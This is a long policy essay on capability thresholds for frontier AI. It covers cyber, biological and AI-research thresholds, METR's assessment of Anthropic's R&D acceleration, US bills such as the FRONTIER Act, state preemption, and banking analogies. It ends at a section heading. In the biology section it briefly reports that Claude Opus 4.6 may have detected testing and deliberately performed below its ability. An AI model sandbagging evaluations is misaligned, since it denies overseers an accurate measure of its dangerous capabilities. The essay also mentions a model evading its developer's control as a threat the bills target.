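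The token budget raises a similar difficulty. Performance on the range improves steadily as models get more tokens, by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million, and researchers have not found a point where it levels off. A model that always fails at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion. Two companies' results would not be comparable without a fixed budget, but a well-funded attacker can use more tokens than the test allows.

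The strongest models had already crossed this threshold before the paper came out, so it can distinguish them from weaker models but not from each other. Anterola and colleagues want further thresholds above it, for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets. They note that one system of AI agents has found 203 confirmed zero-day flaws in open-source software. To test for the first ability, they suggest using a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities on which the best models succeed about a fifth of the time, but they don't propose a score at which safeguards would begin.

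They don't specify the enhanced safeguards either. Under their minimum, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to respond in April, but one could have restricted its model to vetted customers while the other added a filter. The paper's estimates of the harm remaining after these two responses differ more than a hundredfold. An outsider could still run the test today and compare the results, which company frameworks usually don't allow. No authority can yet penalise a developer for ignoring the result, since under California's SB 53 developers can be penalised only for breaking their own frameworks. The researchers think enforcement could come through the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53.

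### Why biology yields no number

For cyberattacks, analysts can count incidents, estimate losses and correct their estimates when the next year's figures arrive. They can't do this for biological attacks, because sophisticated modern ones are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put the base rate at effectively zero. Experts can estimate how many people would try in a year, how often they would succeed and how many they would kill, and can state how unsure they are, but there is no record of attacks to check these estimates against.

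A model most directly affects an attack's chance of success. The paper calculates this chance by dividing the attack into stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. Suppose an attack has two stages, and a novice has a 40 per cent chance of planning it correctly and a 1 per cent chance of doing the practical work. The overall chance is 0.4 per cent. A model that doubled either stage's chance would double the overall chance. But because neither can exceed 100 per cent, better planning can multiply the overall chance by 2.5 at most, while better practical work could in principle multiply it by 100.

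The researchers would therefore count only a model's help with the stages that are now hardest, which mostly require materials or practical skill. They argue that models can offer little further help by supplying information. This is reasonable if would-be attackers already plan well. If they don't, as in the invented example, a model could double their chance of success without its help counting towards the threshold. The researchers also expect laboratory automation and specialised biological software to erode the practical barriers, so they treat this protection as temporary.

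Developers already run many biological evaluations, but none could serve as the common test. That test would have to be accepted across companies, cover every stage of the chain, and be hard enough that models don't all score near the maximum, as they do on written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent, so models still have room to improve, but the test covers only one stage.

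Anthropic's trials, in which people work on a task with a model's help, come closest to covering the whole chain, but no other company runs them and outsiders can't repeat them. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The rise and the fall could both be noise because the samples were so small. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

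Shared wording cannot replace a test, even though the companies' biological thresholds look similar. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading of its higher threshold, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It concluded that the wording was wrong, not that the models had crossed the threshold, and has since rewritten it. If that wording had been the common minimum, each company could have read it differently.

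Anterola and colleagues instead describe the minimum they would set if they had the data. A panel of experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage. A computer would repeatedly draw values from those ranges and calculate the overall chance of success each time. The model would cross the threshold if, in at least a tenth of the runs, it multiplied that chance by an agreed factor, such as two. More disagreement among the experts would widen the ranges and make a crossing more likely, which would give companies a reason to pay for better studies. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on methods for these estimates in connection with the EU's AI Act.

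Even then, the minimum would be set for attacks far larger than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 well before it reached the biological minimum.

### Five times the usual pace

For AI research, the paper does produce a rule that someone could apply now. The minimum is AI progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. To set it, Anterola and colleagues looked for a speed of progress that all three leading companies had already accepted as a warning. They didn't try to estimate harm, because nobody has seen automated AI research and its consequences could take many forms.

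They measure progress with a capability index. If a company's best model scores *C*₁ on one date and a later model scores *C*₂, the rate of progress is *C*₂ − *C*₁ divided by the time between the two models. The company crosses the threshold if that rate is at least five times its earlier trend and the two models are at least three months apart.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before, so the calculation goes back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos:

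(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The usual rate is based on the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

Several choices in this calculation could change the result. The researchers propose using Epoch AI's index, but the calculation uses Anthropic's scores, which come from different benchmarks. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to programming and agentic work, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. The proposal also calls for a trend line through a company's scores in a fixed period, such as 2024, but the calculation draws a line between the scores of just two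 models, the second from 2025. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead would raise the ratio to 3.29. None of these changes brings the ratio for Mythos to five, but they might decide the result in a closer case.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI, whose Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two by counting the extra progress each implies. Twice the usual pace for a year produces one extra year of progress. Five times the usual pace for three months produces fifteen months of progress, which is also one year more than usual. Google's phrase "substantially accelerating" contains no number, so Anterola and colleagues consider it compatible with either threshold.

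They chose the version that takes more advanced AI to reach, since every company should be willing to accept it. This makes the minimum very lax. A developer that progressed at four times its usual rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as the rule was meant to catch, without ever crossing the threshold. The method also lets companies control the result. If OpenAI rewrote its threshold to require eight times the usual pace, the same reasoning would raise the minimum for everyone to eight times the usual pace.

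The rule is stricter than Anthropic's threshold in one way, because it drops Anthropic's conditions about what caused the speed-up and whether progress will accelerate further. A company that reached five times the usual pace by buying more chips would also cross the threshold. The researchers argue that faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. But the common rule, unlike Anthropic's, can't include expected progress. An acceleration counts only once a better model exists, and by then that model may already be speeding up work on the next one.

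### What METR measured at Anthropic

A much larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has since tested how fast Anthropic is developing AI. Researchers examined internal data and interviewed employees over about eleven weeks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

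METR estimates, in conclusions quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that its own doubling threshold had been met. Even the top of METR's interval is far below the factor of five that would trigger the common minimum.

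The data included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when the company could first use it, but they expect to rely on public release dates. A company could then slow its measured progress by delaying a model's release, and the rule would work worst when a developer kept its best systems for its own research.

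METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they are even roughly right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity corresponds to only a doubling of overall progress, so a threshold based on productivity would have to be much higher than one based on progress.

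METR also found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, though it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data arrived. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't follow much of the reasoning. It also says that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of this evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too.

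That is a fair reason for secrecy, but secrecy limits what a common minimum can achieve. The public could check a rule based on published index scores, but such a rule would miss internal models and would not identify causes. An auditor with access to a company's data could examine both, though the public would have to trust the auditor. Relying on an auditor may be worthwhile. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so published scores may also become less useful.

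### What experts wanted from a threshold

Two years before this, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked experts how thresholds should work. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited, collected between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, who come from government, business, universities and civil society. The other 111 invitees were AI researchers from outside the network. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements, and the public could respond to a separate consultation.

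They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce, and thought companies should disclose any breach. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, since a company that wants to stay below a limit might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not.

The proposed cyber minimum meets the first of these wishes fairly well, because an outside body can run the test. The research minimum meets it less well. Independent authors proposed it, but they took the number from the companies' own documents, so in effect the companies alone set it.

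The experts did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, the step Anterola and colleagues find hardest. They also did not agree on what a company should do after crossing one, beyond reporting it. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. The survey had no direct question about this, and its designers acknowledge that presenting 98 statements about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The answers also predate most of the laws and every threshold crossing described here, so they are better evidence of what people want from a threshold than of where to set one.

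### When the minimum becomes the target

One objection to any common minimum is that developers will treat it as the level to aim for. Being stricter costs money and delays releases, and a company at the minimum can tell customers and courts that it meets the agreed standard. If careful developers lower their standards while careless ones improve only slightly, the minimum could increase the overall risk.

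Whether a common minimum reduces risk when stricter developers relax their thresholds to match it depends on how the harm comes about. In a hypothetical case, four developers require safeguards once a model raises novices' success in a weapons-related trial by 5, 10, 20 and 40 percentage points respectively. A legislature then sets a common minimum at 20, so the fourth developer has to tighten its threshold, and the first two relax theirs to match. Before the law, an unguarded model could give an attacker a gain of almost 40 points. Afterwards, the most helpful unguarded model gives less than 20, although attackers may have more unguarded models to choose from, which adds some risk. A minimum can therefore help against misuse even if every developer relaxes to it, provided that it is stricter than the weakest existing threshold.

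The same reasoning fails for AI research, where much of the danger arises inside the company doing the research. If Anthropic replaced its doubling threshold with the common factor of five, another company's improvement would not make up for it. OpenAI and Google would not have to improve, because the researchers chose the factor so that both companies already met it. The objection is therefore strongest against the AI research threshold, which is also the easiest part of the proposal to adopt.

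Competition has also been pulling developers towards one another's standards, with no common minimum. Anterola and colleagues see this pressure as the main reason to have a minimum, since a careful company would no longer have to compete with one that ignores the danger. A minimum would stop the decline in standards only if it were set above the level companies would have reached anyway.

Enforcement could give developers another reason to promise only the minimum, since a law like SB 53 already gives them a reason to promise less. A legislature could weaken that incentive by requiring each developer to justify its own threshold, as the EU's Code does, even if that threshold meets the common minimum. A developer that copied the factor of five would then have to explain why progress at four times the usual pace needed no extra precautions.

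## Thresholds set and revised by a regulator

Any common minimum will need changing as models and tests improve. In the third arrangement, the legislature states an aim, such as preventing mass casualties, and an agency writes and revises the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that an agency can act more often than a legislature and usually knows more about the subject. A statute is harder to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and survives legal challenges that would defeat a regulation. Many American laws therefore put a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in a regulation.

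President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described dangerous models in words, for instance as ones that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons. It told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations, which the states later copied, applied only until Commerce defined those conditions.

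California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given an agency a much narrower power. From 2027 the agency could have reset the bill's compute threshold, but the bill would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could have changed that figure. If 10^26 operations cost $150 million, for example, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have extended coverage only to models above about 6.7 × 10^25, because smaller ones would have cost less than $100 million. An earlier version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have accounted for better training methods, but legislators dropped it while amending the bill in response to complaints that the bill would stifle innovation.

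### How an agency changes the number

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10^25 by a delegated act, a measure that amends less essential parts of a law without new legislation. The Commission drafts the change, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months or withdraw the power. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. However, this power covers only the threshold that determines which models are in scope. Each provider sets its own capability thresholds for biology or cyberattacks in a framework that the AI Office reviews.

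An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. The institute's paper estimates that this process takes several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a threshold that takes 18 months to change will be about five times too high when it takes effect. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline.

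In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded this threshold. The Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, but the measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little. An AI regulator that could change the compute threshold, but not replace compute with another measure, could have the same problem.

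Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that an agency could easily keep criteria for models up to date. They propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies, whatever models they train. A threshold based on a company's size probably stays useful longer than one based on compute, but it determines only which companies the law covers, so someone would still have to decide how dangerous a model those companies may release.

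### What American courts allow

Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The institute's paper illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The court ruled for the department because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better. If an agency interpreted "substantial help to a novice" as a gain of ten percentage points, a court could likewise reject that reading, unless the statute expressly directed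 the agency to define the phrase.

Express permission may not be enough if the agency later wants a different kind of threshold. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agency has licensed models by training compute for ten years, then adds a capability threshold because a new kind of system needs little compute. A court inclined towards deregulation could rule that Congress never clearly authorised the wider scheme.

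Congress could grant broader powers, but under the nondelegation doctrine it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. So far this test has been easy to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935, and it applied the same lenient test in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter version, in which Congress makes all the relevant policy decisions and agencies fill in the details. Under that version, Congress might have to decide itself how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

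The Constitution also requires fair notice of what a law forbids. Courts apply this vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal penalties and more leniently to business regulation. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters because the FCC had tightened its indecency policy only after the programmes aired. An AI regulator could therefore lower a threshold for future releases, but would struggle to punish a company for a model it had released under the old threshold.

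### Who sets, who decides and who can block

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but developers would still set their own capability thresholds. Much as in California, each large developer would have to publish a framework that identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

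It is unclear whether the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for thresholds could include a number. The Under Secretary could argue that the power to set these requirements includes the power to set a minimum threshold. A developer would reply that the bill refers to the thresholds the developer uses, and could cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". After *Loper Bright*, a court would settle this without deferring to the Under Secretary. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the bill to specify whether the Under Secretary can set a number.

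The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold, and those for company revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, although better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The restriction stops a regulator from gradually extending its reach to smaller developers, but it also prevents the Under Secretary from acting on capable models below the compute threshold, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

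The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This threshold sets no fixed limit on risk. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a one in ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

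If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without first going to court. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by distilling the model.

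The bill has not become law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new session.

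The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Developers would publish their own frameworks, but these wouldn't have to include capability thresholds. Under one of the document's options for blocking models, the agency could act only on specific failings, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.

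In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a narrower test. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

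| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer, within minimum requirements from the Under Secretary | No threshold required; the developer explains how it evaluates each risk | The developer's framework; the bill fixes only the size of the harm |
| Who decides that a model is too dangerous | A licensed verifier for the largest companies; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | The developer or an independent evaluator | An evaluator reports to Commerce, and a judge decides |
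| Grounds for a block | Imminent catastrophic risk | Significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent danger of harm above the stated figures |
| Who can block | The Secretary of Commerce | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Status | In House committee in September; revisions outlined in November | Policy proposal | Draft circulating among lawmakers |

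The word "imminent" could make the October draft hard to use. If a model raised novices' success in a weapons-related trial well above every developer's threshold, but nobody knew of an attacker using it, a judge might not consider an attack imminent. The FRONTIER Act is less demanding, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model is available, even if nobody expects an attack.

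A company has understandable reasons to want a judge involved. Export-control restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies and officers from suspending a model. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* said the draft represents the June framework. The draft includes the framework's option of going through a court but omits the power to block a model because its evaluation was missing or inadequate.

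Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill. The News describes it as addressing catastrophic risks from AI but does not specify who would set or enforce a threshold. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go much further than the House bill. It would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years, and it would let inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

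### Blocking a model because its safeguards are too weak

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader power than the one in the company's draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists government authority to block models deemed unsafe after independent testing, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. Authorities could block a model above a given capability level if its safeguards did not match that level, without waiting for a disaster to become imminent. Of the proposals from Anthropic and the House, this comes closest to a capability threshold that a regulator enforces, although Amodei called it an early outline.

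Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own most advanced models, except for safety work. Congress would set the length of the wait and an agency could make it stricter, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an agency can only loosen the threshold that determines what the Act covers.

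Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar and Amodei disagree about whether any safeguards could be good enough for such a system. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would learn that it was wrong, which matters because a threshold that depends on safeguards is useful only if someone can tell when they are inadequate.

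Others fear that the regulator would serve the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules are made for developers with large legal teams, incumbents get to write them and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down.

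The first complaint is partly right, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. But the proposed duties fall mainly on the largest developers, so a start-up would bear few of the costs until it had grown considerably. Anthropic's June framework addresses the second complaint by suggesting limits on an agency's discretion, equal treatment of developers and quick judicial review. Those limits would make it harder for officials to abuse the power, but also harder to use it against a dangerous model when the evidence was incomplete.

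Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but worries that a company could satisfy the law with a document written for that purpose. He notes that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy.

OpenAI's June blueprint would make evaluation compulsory but would not let the evaluator stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would test models before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay by an understaffed office. But if CAISI finished only eight of twelve evaluations on time, the other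 four models could reach the public without a completed test, and those might be the hardest to assess.

OpenAI has also supported state laws that resemble one another. Broadband Breakfast reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called this "reverse federalism" in July, meaning that matching state laws would serve as a national standard until Congress passed one.

### The White House accord

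On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense.

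If government officials write the standards, the six companies will have a common minimum set from outside the industry, but if the companies write them, they will be regulating themselves, with a deadline to meet. In either case the standards will lack the force of a regulation, and a company could adopt good internal controls while keeping a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities.

### Floor or ceiling

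A federal threshold can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which preempts, or overrides, stricter state requirements. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, such as nuisance law, and could protect children or regulate how people use AI. The official summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this preemption clause targets. In an earlier draft, the clause would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the introduced version has no end date.

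The effect of a federal compute trigger depends on whether it is a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the federal trigger of 10^26. Federal law requires nothing of the company for this model. California could lower its own trigger to 10^25 and require a framework and test summaries, but only if the federal trigger is a floor. The FRONTIER Act preempts state duties for anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including companies too small for its own requirements. Models below 10^26 would therefore be exempt from such duties under both federal and state law. If the Under Secretary later raised the trigger, more models would become exempt.

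Utah's HB 286 would have come under this clause even though it used the federal threshold of 10^26 operations. It covered developers of models above that threshold and required the larger developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would bar the core of the bill, whereas a federal floor might let it stand. The Trump administration opposed HB 286 in February, and it died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate in December, Fiefia accepted that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but said that even three years of preemption was "a lifetime in AI".

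Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that most of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

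The estimate is weak evidence about frontier safety rules because it covers state AI laws in general. California, New York and Illinois have closely matching frontier laws, and a developer can often satisfy all three by following the strictest, for instance by sending California its incident reports within New York's 72-hour deadline. The association's president, Matt Schruers, gives a stronger example of conflicting rules from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. The three frontier laws do not appear to conflict in this way, though laws in twenty states might.

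Anthropic's position on preemption has been unclear. In its June framework, the company opposed overriding state law unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Its October draft would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. The company may have accepted preemption in October to get a bill passed, or it may have changed its mind.

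The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treats some of them as preempted by federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power.

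Trahan's November revisions would make the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but set a much higher size threshold for companies than the federal law does, so that its stricter deadline applied to fewer of them. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the state law, while a court that compared them provision by provision could keep the 24-hour deadline for the largest companies and apply the federal rule to the rest. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would match the strongest state protections in federal law and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of preemption.

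## What other industries show about limits set by the regulated firm

Most of the American AI laws and bills rely on developers to write their own capability thresholds or to judge whether a model has crossed them. Regulators of banks, food ingredients and aircraft have relied on firms in similar ways for decades, long enough for auditors and accident investigators to measure the results.

These firms had different amounts of freedom. Bank regulators decided how much capital a given amount of risk requires and let banks estimate the risk. American aviation law sets the safety standard, but a manufacturer's employees can certify that an aircraft meets it. A food company can decide for itself that an ingredient is safe, without telling anyone. California's SB 53 lets an AI developer both choose and apply its threshold. That is more freedom than banks or aircraft makers had, but the developer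 must publish the threshold.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets, which a bank calculates by multiplying each loan by a percentage reflecting its risk. If the requirement is 10 per cent, a loan of €100 million with a risk weight of 50 per cent needs €5 million of capital.

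Regulators originally set the weights themselves, and they gave a loan to a sound company the same weight as a loan to a shaky one. In 2004 the Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, adopted Basel II, which let banks use internal models if their supervisors approved. A bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, what share of the loan it would then lose. It put these estimates into the regulators' formula. Required capital is proportional to the share lost, so a bank that lowered its estimate of that share from 40 per cent to 20 per cent halved the capital it needed for the loan.

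Banks' average risk weights soon differed widely, but this could have been because the banks held different loans. In 2012 the Basel Committee therefore asked 32 large banks to assess the same borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier, but not on how risky either one was. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the share of a loan lost in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

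To show how this affected capital ratios, the committee assumed that every bank reported a ratio of 10 per cent, then recalculated each one using the median risk weights. For 22 of the 32 banks, the result was within one percentage point of 10 per cent. The lowest ratio was 7.8 per cent and the highest was 11.8 per cent.

In a wider sample of about 100 banks, up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights was legitimate, because it came from real differences in what the banks owned. A bank whose estimate was far from the others' could also still have been right, since nobody knew the true risk. The borrowers in the exercise rarely default, so banks had few past losses to learn from. Some relied on expert judgement, or applied data about medium-sized companies to very large ones. The exercise may therefore make bank models look worse than they are for ordinary loans, but it is a better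 guide to AI, because developers have even less data about catastrophes than the banks had about defaults.

For a second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report from the Basel Committee (2013), 17 banks assessed the same trading portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24 and 30 per cent of the mean. When the committee recalculated one of the risk measures with the same data length, percentile and scaling method for every bank, the variation fell by only about a third. The rest came from the profit and loss histories that each bank had calculated for the portfolios. If AI regulators fixed only the settings of a test, such as the number of attempts, much of the disagreement might also remain.

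Neither exercise could establish whether banks had chosen low estimates to save capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) came closer by comparing German banks' estimates with actual default rates. The estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models implied.

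### A floor under the models

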